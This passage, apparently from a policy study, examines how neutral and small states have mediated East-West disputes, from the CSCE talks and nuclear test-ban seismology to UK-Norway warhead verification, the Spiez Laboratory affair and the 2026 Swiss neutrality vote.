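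The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years. Western governments wanted new commitments on human rights, and the Soviet Union wanted a conference on disarmament in Europe. In December 1981 eight neutral and non-aligned states presented a complete draft of the final document. Much of the 33-page text was language that delegates had already provisionally agreed, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, *Madrid Conference*). Such a draft is useful because it limits the argument to the passages still in dispute. But Poland had imposed martial law three days earlier. Western governments refused to negotiate as if nothing had happened, and the meeting later adjourned until November 1982.

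The group tried again in March 1983 with a draft that provided for a meeting of experts on human rights but left out one that the Americans wanted on "human contacts", such as family visits and emigration. The following month, the group's leaders admitted in a message to the British prime minister that a compromise could not satisfy every demand (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1983). Britain called the draft a useful basis that needed improvement (Hansard, 1983). On 17 June the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, offered a version that divided the remaining issues between the two sides and gave the Americans their meeting on human contacts. All the participants except Malta accepted a final text in July.

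Ghebali considers the neutral draft, as González adapted it, instrumental in the agreement. *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983), written for the US Congress by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, gives more weight to Moscow's surprise decision to accept the meeting on human contacts. The two explanations are compatible, since the draft gave the Soviet government something to accept once it wanted its disarmament conference badly enough, as it had not in Belgrade. The last step did not require a neutral author, since Spain had joined NATO a year earlier.

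Malta held out for a separate meeting on Mediterranean security until September, when it accepted a face-saving Swedish proposal. It gave way after the other 34 states decided to go ahead without it, which they could hardly have done to the Soviet Union.

### Inspections at Stockholm

The Madrid agreement led to a conference in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986 on reducing the risk of surprise attack in Europe. NATO proposed detailed exchanges of military information, with inspections to check them. The Soviet Union preferred general pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and called the Western plans spying. The neutral and non-aligned states presented their own proposal in March 1984 and a revised one in November 1985. Both proposals focused on practical measures, such as advance notice of exercises, and left out the pledge on nuclear weapons.

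In August 1986 the head of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm and accepted inspections on Soviet territory. Two weeks before the deadline, the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported that the two sides were still far apart on the details.

| Issue | Soviet position | NATO position | Final terms |
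|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a state must accept each year | 2 | 5 | 3, with no more than 1 from the same state |
| Aircraft for inspections | Soviet | From a neutral state, with navigators from both sides | Chosen by agreement between the two states |
| Troops in an exercise before other states may send observers | 18,000 | 6,000 | 17,000 |

NATO feared that the host state would supply defective aircraft to obstruct an inspection. The neutral and non-aligned states, whose help with the text the powers had accepted, offered to provide aircraft and crews. The Eastern side refused to let neutral crews fly over its territory.

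The final rules, in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), were much more exact than the 1962 memorandum. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection and had to give reasons, but a dispute over those reasons could not delay the visit. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air, and sent their report to all 35 states. They could not enter restricted military sites, but governments had to keep those sites as small as possible.

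This was the first East-West agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activities on its own territory. Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat, points out that three inspections a year could do little to prevent a surprise attack, and that the breakthrough was Soviet acceptance of the principle of inspection. Neutral drafting helped the delegates reach agreement, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 mattered more. By then, the group had been proposing practical measures for a year, with little response from Moscow.

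### The UN working group on cyber security

A chair has more control over a text than an ordinary delegate does. The chair decides when to circulate a draft, whose objections to address in the next one, and when to stop revising. The Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber chaired a United Nations working group on state conduct in cyberspace from 2019 to 2021. Russia had sponsored the group, while the United States preferred a smaller group of experts that met in parallel. Any UN member could take part in Lauber's group, and every decision needed consensus.

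Lauber used something close to the single-text method. His team circulated a preliminary draft in March 2020, collected comments and revised it several times, with the last version appearing two days before the final vote. About 150 countries and observers took part, and they made nearly 200 written submissions, according to Gold, in *Unexpectedly, All UN Countries Agreed on a Cybersecurity Report. So What?*

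Even so, no single text was acceptable to every country, so Lauber divided the material, as ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) describes. The points everyone could accept went into a consensus report, which the group adopted on 12 March 2021. Disputed ideas went into a summary that Lauber issued on his own responsibility, so no government had to endorse them. The group also published a collection of national statements where governments could record their objections, as Lauber explained in Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of the third session of the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG)*. Iran formally dissociated itself from the report but did not block it.

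In the report, all UN members reaffirmed voluntary rules of conduct from 2015, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. They also mentioned protecting medical facilities and, at China's insistence, securing technology supply chains. To reach agreement, they dropped references to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and weakened the language on human rights. The United States reluctantly accepted a mention of possible binding obligations but had the words "states agreed" removed from the start of every clause. The report is not legally binding and has no means of checking compliance.

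There is little sign that governments changed their behaviour. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off thousands of users in Ukraine and other European countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied it. Some governments may have held back from attacks because of the rules, but outsiders have no way to tell.

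The talks lasted longer than many expected. A second group, chaired by Singapore, kept meeting during the war in Ukraine and adopted its own consensus report on 11 July 2025, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* (2025). It also set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. Lauber's report therefore did more to keep rival governments talking to each other than to restrain them.

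### Norway and the cluster munitions ban

Norway took the opposite approach to cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets don't explode when they land, but kill civilians years later. In November 2006, at a UN arms control forum that works by consensus, states could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited willing governments to negotiate one elsewhere.

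In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The rules in Dublin allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the treaty. Norway acted as an advocate in this process, since it was pursuing its own goal rather than mediating between two disputants.

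The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, though they can ask for extensions. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million bomblets. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania, which feared a Russian attack, left the treaty in March 2025.

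### Including the powers or getting strong terms

In 2011, governments had to choose between strong terms and wide membership. In the consensus forum, the United States backed a weaker agreement that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. This ban would have covered a large part of the American stock, and Russia and China might have joined. Many members of the Norwegian-led treaty opposed the agreement because it would have given newer cluster munitions legal approval, and the negotiations collapsed. These opponents kept a clear ban but gave up a chance to remove many old weapons from the largest arsenals.

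Whether a third state can achieve its aim without the great powers depends on what it wants to limit. Each stock of cluster munitions that a country destroys makes civilians safer, even if other countries keep theirs. But when two rivals compete in a technology, each will usually accept limits only if the other does too. A treaty among other countries may put some public pressure on the rivals, but it cannot settle their dispute.

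When both powers have to agree, the drafter may have to narrow the text to what they will accept. The 1963 treaty covered fewer kinds of tests than the eight had wanted, but it clearly banned the ones it did cover, and the powers could check compliance. Lauber's report covered many more subjects, but its commitments were much weaker. The narrower kind of agreement is usually the better aim for a third state that wants to change what the powers do, because each power can tell when the other has broken it.

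## Supplying shared measurements and testing inspections

The 1963 treaty left the dispute over underground tests unresolved. That dispute was partly about whose seismometers, which record ground movement, to trust. Both sides had them, but neither wanted a treaty to depend on the other's. A government can falsify records from its own stations, and one that dislikes a treaty can exaggerate how easily others could cheat.

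A third state can take measurements itself and give both sides the same data. It can also provide a site and staff for rehearsing inspections before a treaty exists. In both cases, the powers draw their own conclusions.

### The Conference of Experts

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to discuss how to police a nuclear test ban. It was the first big attempt to settle the facts about detecting tests, and no neutral state took part. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent one each. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inside account released by the CIA, Scoville writes that the three smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared.

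The experts agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air or the oceans. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves. In 1958 the experts had data from just one such nuclear test, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

Their main method for telling an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves down at some stations. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record this first movement clearly, so the size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. *Seismological Methods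 for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the rival plans.

| Plan | Stations | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110, plus existing earthquake stations | Spacing based on detecting explosions in the air |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus 10 ships | Identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

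Western experts rejected using existing earthquake stations because, at most of them, someone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. The conference recommended a network based on the British plan. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and the whole network would need roughly 5,000. The experts expected between 20 and 100 events a year to remain unexplained, but did not settle who could order inspections of the sites where they occurred.

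Evidence did sometimes change minds. The Soviets presented theoretical figures for how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances, which the Soviets accepted with minor changes. Scoville took this as a sign that Moscow wanted an agreement.

The consensus lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, according to the new data, the network could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5. The American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes would look like explosions of 5 kilotons. The Soviets refused to consider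 the data because the American seismometers differed from those the conference had specified. When experts from the three nuclear powers met again in late 1959, they could not agree on a joint statement and attached three separate sets of views to their report.

The American revision was badly wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what a good network could detect. The Americans also assumed that an underground explosion of about 20 kilotons would produce a seismic magnitude of 4.75, but about 10 kilotons was enough in Nevada, and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. According to Richards and Zavales, the network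 that the experts recommended in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963.

The experts had based their conclusions on very little data, nearly all of it American. The Soviets had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test, so they could not check the American results against their own. The conference had also not agreed on how to revise its findings when new evidence arrived, so each side treated a scientific correction as a negotiating move.

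### How an array recognises an explosion

Seismologists later found better clues than the first movement of the ground. An explosion mainly squeezes the surrounding rock, which produces strong compressional waves that travel like sound and arrive first. An earthquake also produces strong shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side and arrive later. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion. Depth helps too, because an event tens of kilometres down is too deep to be an explosion in a drilled hole.

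A small explosion thousands of kilometres away may be hard to pick out from the vibrations from wind, traffic and the sea. An array helps by spreading many seismometers over a wide area. A wave from a distant event reaches each instrument at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the recordings so that the wave lines up, then adds them. With 25 instruments, the signal becomes 25 times larger while random noise grows only fivefold, so the ratio of signal to noise is five times higher. The differences in arrival time also show which direction the wave came from.

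In 1968, Norway and the United States agreed to build a large seismic array, NORSAR, in south-eastern Norway at American expense. The Americans wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests and to learn which of their own tests the Soviets could detect, since a blast that NORSAR missed would probably escape Soviet instruments too. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records, and according to a book review published by PRIO, the array "had them all". That is hard to take literally for the smallest tests, which even today's global network could miss, but the comparison let both countries check the array's performance against their own secret records.

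### The seismic experts' group

Sweden wanted scientists from several countries to work on detection together. In 1966 it called a meeting of experts, with participants expected from Japan, India, Australia and Canada, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid*. After another such meeting in 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Console writes in *The GSE Story* that they saw the need for a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments.

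Neutral members of the Geneva disarmament forum proposed an expert commission in 1962, and on 22 July 1976 the forum set up the Group of Scientific Experts. NORSAR (1978) reported that two of its seismologists took part from early on. The group worked on which seismic stations to use, how to exchange their data and what this would cost. It did not negotiate a nuclear test ban, so governments could send scientists without committing themselves to one.

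The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was basic measurements from the recordings, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was, which stations were to send routinely. Level II was the full recordings, which other countries could request for events that interested them. Level I data were easy to send over the slow communication links of the 1970s, but users had to trust whoever had read the recording. With the full recordings, each government's scientists could do the analysis themselves.

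Three global trials moved the system towards sharing full recordings.

| Trial | What countries exchanged | How they processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly basic measurements | National centres sent data to experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Basic measurements and full recordings | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1995 | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | One experimental centre near Washington |

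Dahlman was still chairing the group when it met in Geneva in the year of the second trial (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). By then, Soviet and American data centres were both using recordings from the same international network. According to NORSAR, its own Svein Mykkeltveit led the planning for the third trial. That trial was meant to test the system under realistic conditions (*GSETT 3*, 1994).

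Governments began negotiating a complete test ban in 1994 and opened the treaty for signature in 1996. Its seismic network closely follows the 1995 trial, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. Other instruments detect the sound of explosions in the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the system, counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The experts' group saved the negotiators years of designing and testing a network, though scientists did not bring about the treaty, which governments negotiated only after the Cold War had ended.

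The network still cannot settle every dispute. In February 2026 the United States released details of its claim that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site, in western China, on 22 June 2020. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 720 kilometres away. China denied the accusation and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing (JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026)).

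The CTBTO confirmed that its system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The system can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not say with confidence what had caused them. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could not "confirm or refute" the claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Its refusal to endorse an accusation by the United States, the ally that had paid for its first array, is better evidence of its independence than a declaration of neutrality would be.

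Inspectors on the ground might be able to find out more. The treaty provides for such inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. China will have little reason to accept the results unless its own scientists can examine the recordings, a problem the Hardtack data also raised in 1959.

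### Rehearsing the dismantling of a warhead

A seismometer in one country can detect a nuclear explosion in another without revealing how the bomb works. Checking that a country is dismantling its nuclear warheads is much harder. Inspectors need to know that the object in front of them is a real warhead and that nobody removes the nuclear material during dismantlement. The owner wants to keep the design secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from helping states without nuclear weapons to obtain them. An American study in the 1960s concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn some design secrets before they could be confident, according to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019).

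In 2005 Britain offered to work on this problem with other states, and Norway accepted. In 2007 British weapons scientists and four Norwegian institutes, including NORSAR, began the UK-Norway Initiative. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, took part as an independent observer. This was the first time a nuclear-armed state had worked with a state without nuclear weapons on this kind of research.

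Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their first exercises, which took place in Norway. An imaginary country called Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and inspectors from another imaginary country, Luvania, came to check the dismantling of one. To avoid revealing real secrets, the partners swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspectors, and the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. After a first visit in December 2008 to learn about the site, the inspectors returned in June 2009 and followed the bomb through several days of work:

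1. They swept the dismantling area with radiation detectors to make sure that nobody had hidden nuclear material there.
2. They sealed the area and the containers. Each seal carried glitter set in glue, in a random pattern that would be hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the patterns and later flicked between old and new pictures to spot any change.
3. After each stage of the work, they checked that the declared container still held the right kind of radioactive material and that every other container held none.
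4. At the end, the container went to a store that the inspectors could monitor.

The hosts were just as careful. They took the inspectors' phones and watches and searched each inspector with a metal detector. They gave the inspectors numbered notepads and read them before releasing any notes. They also supplied all the equipment for the secure area and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

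Many practical things went wrong. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. The cloth the hosts used to cover secret tools could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out. The partners only pretended to check whether the equipment was genuine, a step that would be essential in a real inspection.

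The exercise also did not solve a more basic problem, which researchers call the initialisation problem. The inspectors could follow an object through the building, but they could not prove that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. A cheating government could hand over a convincing fake and keep the real weapon. Documents about the bomb's history offered some reassurance, but the government being inspected had supplied them.

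Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. This reflected their good relationship more than the strength of the checks. Norway and Britain are allies, and the teams became friendlier as the work went on. They later distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Rivals need an inspection system that gives them confidence when there is little trust.

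The partners made the next exercise harder. In December 2010 Norway sent inspectors to a British site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans and misunderstood what the storage facility was for. The hosts would not explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detectors would work. They left without a usable inspection plan.

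This failure was useful to the Norwegians. Plant writes that it showed them the security problems the British had described were genuine. The two countries concluded that governments should agree on terms, procedures and each side's rights well before inspectors arrive, and that inspectors will probably need several visits to understand a site.

### The information barrier

The partners' best-known product was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows only whether it passes an agreed test. A detector picks up gamma rays from a closed container, and a small computer compares them with what the owner has declared. A green light means the declared material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the measurements.

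In the 2009 exercise the device only had to recognise cobalt, but the partners later adapted it for plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains far more of the isotope plutonium-239 than of plutonium-240. The exact mix in a warhead may be secret, so the device shows only whether the ratio of the two exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012 the partners tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy.

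The inspectors cannot tell from the simple display whether the host has rigged the device to show green every time, and the host cannot tell whether the device secretly stores measurements. Norway and Britain therefore designed the device together from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any part for a spare, and could then take the original away to examine. After a measurement, they could examine everything except the data-processing unit, which might still hold secrets. The partners also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check for tampering.

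They concluded that joint design can help both sides trust a device, provided it begins with a detailed specification of which data the device collects and how it analyses them. Both sides also need to guard the device after checking it. But they described their device as a research tool and warned that it would be hard to use in real inspections. False alarms are one difficulty. If a device wrongly showed red for one genuine warhead in fifty, a host that dismantled 200 warheads could expect about four false alarms, and each might look like an attempt to cheat.

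Actual treaties have avoided the problem. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors used simple radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

Plant finds that the UK-Norway Initiative made little technical progress in its first years and was valuable mainly because it showed that such cooperation was possible. Britain achieved much more with the United States in the same period, with far less publicity. In 2011 the two allies rehearsed dismantling a realistic mock warhead containing real nuclear material. But that work does not solve the problem of convincing states outside the alliance. In October 2017 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held a larger exercise at a former British nuclear weapons base. It was the first time the United States had done such research with states without nuclear weapons.

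### Spiez Laboratory in 2018

A neutral laboratory that supplies facts can become a target. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain said the poison was Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Four laboratories analysed samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban on such weapons. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

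Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have confidential results from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to DW, Lavrov said the laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent, and an ingredient used to make it. He also called the presence of Novichok in the sample strange.

Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's head at the time, later said that the organisation had sent every laboratory a control sample containing the BZ ingredient, along with the samples from Salisbury, to test their accuracy. Lavrov had apparently presented a finding from the control sample as evidence from the crime scene.

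A spokesman for the laboratory told the Russian news agency TASS that it was "contractually bound" to keep the OPCW's work confidential. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* points out that it could therefore neither confirm nor deny the claim. The Swiss government expressed its "incomprehension" at the Russian statement in a meeting of the OPCW's executive council.

The pressure also included an alleged attempt to spy on the Spiez laboratory. The Independent's *Salisbury attack* reported that the authorities had caught two suspected Russian agents on their way to Spiez, allegedly with equipment for this purpose, and sent them back to Russia. The case became public in September 2018.

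Swiss officials had made the laboratory easier to draw into the dispute. The OPCW had refused to name the laboratories it used. But on 27 March, when journalists asked whether Switzerland would expel Russian diplomats, the foreign ministry replied that it was waiting for the results of the investigation. According to The Trench, this reply was a strong hint that Spiez was involved. The head of the laboratory's chemistry department had also told a Swiss newspaper that he had "no doubt whatsoever" that the British had identified Novichok correctly (Swissinfo). The statement was accurate, but it let Russia portray the laboratory as taking Britain's side.

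This case shows that a state offering a laboratory should agree in advance who will correct false claims about its results, and how quickly. It should also insist that several laboratories in different countries analyse the same samples. The OPCW did not rely on Spiez alone, so an attack on one laboratory could not discredit the finding.

### Conditions for success

Shared measurements can help only if the disputants agree on what to measure. Ground movement is easy to define, and any country with a seismometer can record it. Whether an object is a genuine warhead is much harder to measure, as are many of the qualities governments might want to check in AI models or chips. A third state should begin by asking both sides which measurement results would change their minds. If neither can name any, better instruments will not resolve the dispute.

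The work also has to start early. The experts of 1958 had less than eight weeks to design a global network, and governments were already waiting to negotiate on the basis of their report. The group that Sweden proposed had 18 years before the main negotiations began, so it could make mistakes in a trial without anyone accusing a government of cheating. A small state can pay for such long preparation because a few specialists and their travel cost much less than a summit. However, the work may never lead to a treaty, and rival governments can point to it as progress while they avoid harder decisions.

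The third state should give both sides the raw data as well as its conclusions, so that a government that dislikes the result has to explain what is wrong with it instead of attacking whoever produced it. Seismic data can be shared this way because the recordings reveal little about a weapon's design. Raw measurements of a warhead would reveal secrets, so the inspection device has to delete them, and both sides have to trust the device instead. A third state should first look for something that instruments can measure from a distance without exposing secrets. If there is nothing suitable, it can offer to help the two sides design and test inspection equipment together, but it should expect this to take many years.

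## Keeping the trust of both sides

A go-between needs the consent of both powers for everything it does, and either can withdraw that consent without giving a reason. A small state can lose this consent by taking sides, having hidden ties to one power, depending on one power's technology or giving in to pressure. Governments also complain about go-betweens they continue to use. Such complaints damage a state's reputation, but the state loses a mandate only when a government refuses its help or gives the job to someone else.

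### Sanctions on Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Swiss government at first declined to copy the European Union's sanctions and promised only to stop people using Switzerland to evade them. It adopted the sanctions four days later under heavy pressure from Western governments. Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?* calls the decision "plain Swiss realpolitik", because staying out would have severely damaged relations with Brussels and Washington. Russia then added Switzerland to its list of "unfriendly" states.

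The first warning that this would affect Swiss hosting came in June 2022. The United Nations had been bringing the Syrian government and opposition to Geneva to discuss a new constitution. Russia's envoy for Syria said that Geneva had lost its neutral status and the talks should move, according to TASS's *Russia no longer sees Geneva as suitable venue for intra-Syrian dialogue*. The Syrian government, a Russian ally, then refused to attend the July session. A UN spokesman reaffirmed Switzerland's neutrality as a venue (AP's *UN envoy*), but this did not help because only the parties' opinion mattered.

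The UN envoy Pedersen (2024) reported in *Briefing to the Security Council* that a search of more than eighteen months had found no alternative to Geneva that both Syrian parties and the proposed host would accept. Even the UN's offices in Nairobi were not acceptable to all of them. Pedersen issued new invitations to Geneva, but the two sides had still not met there when the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

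Syrians probably lost little when the session was cancelled. An analyst quoted in Kurdistan 24's *Geneva Syria constitutional talks postponed for unclear reasons* said the talks had always been deadlocked, and Syria in Transition's *Escaping the rabbit hole* dismissed the venue as a "made-up matter". The dispute over Switzerland's neutrality gave the Syrian government, which did not want to negotiate, an excuse to stay away.

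In August 2022 Switzerland agreed with Ukraine to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, mainly so that the Swiss embassy in Moscow could give consular help to Ukrainians living there. Russia rejected the mandate the next day. A Russian spokesman said that Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" and could be neither an intermediary nor a representative, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*.

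Switzerland also lost arms control work because of the sanctions. The American and Russian officials who oversaw the New START nuclear treaty had last met in Geneva in October 2021. They planned their next meeting for Cairo in November 2022 because Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral (Bloomberg, *Russia, US Put Off First Arms-Treaty Talks Since Ukraine War*, 2022). Russia called off the Cairo meeting a day before it was due to start (Bugos, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*, 2022) and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. The change of venue hurt Geneva's reputation as a home for arms control but probably did not affect the treaty.

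Russia continued to use Switzerland when it suited Moscow. Switzerland still represents Russia in Georgia. Russians and Ukrainians have met discreetly in Geneva since the beginning of the war, according to Burkhalter in *Is International Geneva still neutral ground?*. In February 2026 Russia sent more than twenty officials to Geneva for US-brokered talks with Ukraine. Earlier rounds had taken place in the Middle East and Turkey, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian and Ukrainian Delegations Meet in Geneva* (2026). The talks ended on the second day without significant progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Russia had not withdrawn its complaint about Swiss neutrality, but it no longer stayed away because of it.

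### The Bürgenstock conference of 2024

In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a large conference on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. It did not invite Russia, which had said it would not come. China also stayed away, saying a peace conference needed both warring sides. The conference discussed nuclear safety, prisoner exchanges and the return of Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Many governments welcomed this common ground when the Security Council met afterwards, according to the United Nations' *Amid Escalating Hostilities, Civilian Casualties in Ukraine*.

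A meeting without one of the warring parties can rally support for the other side's aims, but it is not good offices between the two. A host that wants to be useful to both sides later has to consider how the absent side will see the meeting.

China's absence turned out to reflect an objection to that particular conference. Eleven months later, China sent a vice premier to Geneva for trade talks with the United States. Switzerland's sanctions were directed at Russia, and Beijing evidently did not see them as a reason to refuse to hold talks there.

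### Whether neutrality allows sanctions

The Swiss government defends its sanctions by arguing that the law of neutrality forbids military support for a warring state, and that sanctions are neither troops nor weapons. Ignazio Cassis, then president and foreign minister, said in October 2022 that Switzerland "stand[s] for freedom, democracy and our values" and that this was compatible with neutrality. A report led by the FDFA (2022) that month described neutrality as a means of protecting Swiss interests and never an end in itself.

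Switzerland had also set a precedent in 1998, when it joined sanctions on Serbia over Kosovo without a UN mandate. In the parliamentary debate on the issue, one member recalled that the government of the day had concluded that standing aside could harm the credibility of Swiss neutrality more than taking part.

Christoph Blocher, a former minister from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, leads the critics. He argues that a country can also breach neutrality "by starving a warring party", and that the sanctions made Switzerland a party to the conflict. In this view, a neutral state should treat both sides alike, whoever started the war. The government's supporters answer that Russia broke international law by attacking Ukraine, and that treating the two countries alike would ignore this.

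Some people in Geneva object to inconsistency instead. One of Burkhalter's sources said sanctions against a clear aggressor were not the main problem. Some countries doubt Swiss neutrality because Switzerland did not respond as firmly to war crimes in Sudan and Gaza.

The Swiss government has the stronger legal case, since none of the four main duties of a neutral state forbids economic sanctions. But Russia can still refuse to accept a Swiss diplomat as its go-between. A government considering sanctions therefore has to consider which diplomatic roles the target is likely to take away from it, as well as whether the sanctions are legal.

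Switzerland has also applied the law of neutrality against the United States. During the 2026 war with Iran, it banned overflights by American military aircraft, according to The Citizen's *Swiss to vote on whether to tighten neutrality* (2026). American negotiators still met the Iranians in Switzerland that June.

### The vote of September 2026

Blocher and other critics collected about 130,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have made Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed". Switzerland could no longer have cooperated with a military alliance unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent. It could have imposed sanctions on warring states only if the United Nations had adopted them first. The amendment would also have required Switzerland to use its neutrality to mediate.

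On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected the amendment, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Every canton voted against it, and turnout was around 47% (Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026)).

Supporters had argued that Switzerland was losing its credibility as a mediator and Geneva its standing as neutral ground. Stephan Rietiker, president of the campaign group Pro Suisse, said that rising tension between great powers made credible neutrality more important (Le News, *Switzerland's neutrality campaign kicks off ahead of September vote*, 2026). By this reasoning, the result leaves other states with less reason to believe in Swiss neutrality.

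Cassis said that the result was "not a vote against neutrality" and that Switzerland could continue to decide on sanctions case by case (Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026)). The foreign ministry calls neutrality only "one of the factors" that enable Switzerland to offer good offices. The historian Liliane Stadler goes further in *Does neutrality promote peace?*, where she argues that neutrality has been neither necessary nor sufficient for good offices to succeed.

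A strict rule would have given Western governments less reason to press Switzerland to join their sanctions, because its constitution would have forbidden it, and their rivals would have known in advance where Switzerland stood. The drawback, as a factsheet by Volt Switzerland emphasises, is that the Security Council, where Russia and China hold vetoes, would have controlled Swiss decisions on sanctions. The United States also has a veto, so Switzerland could not have sanctioned either side in a war between the United States and China.

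The amendment would have made much less difference to a dispute over chips or AI. Its ban on sanctions covered only states at war, so in peacetime the government could still have joined or refused another country's export controls. A power can therefore learn little from the vote about how Switzerland would behave in such a dispute.

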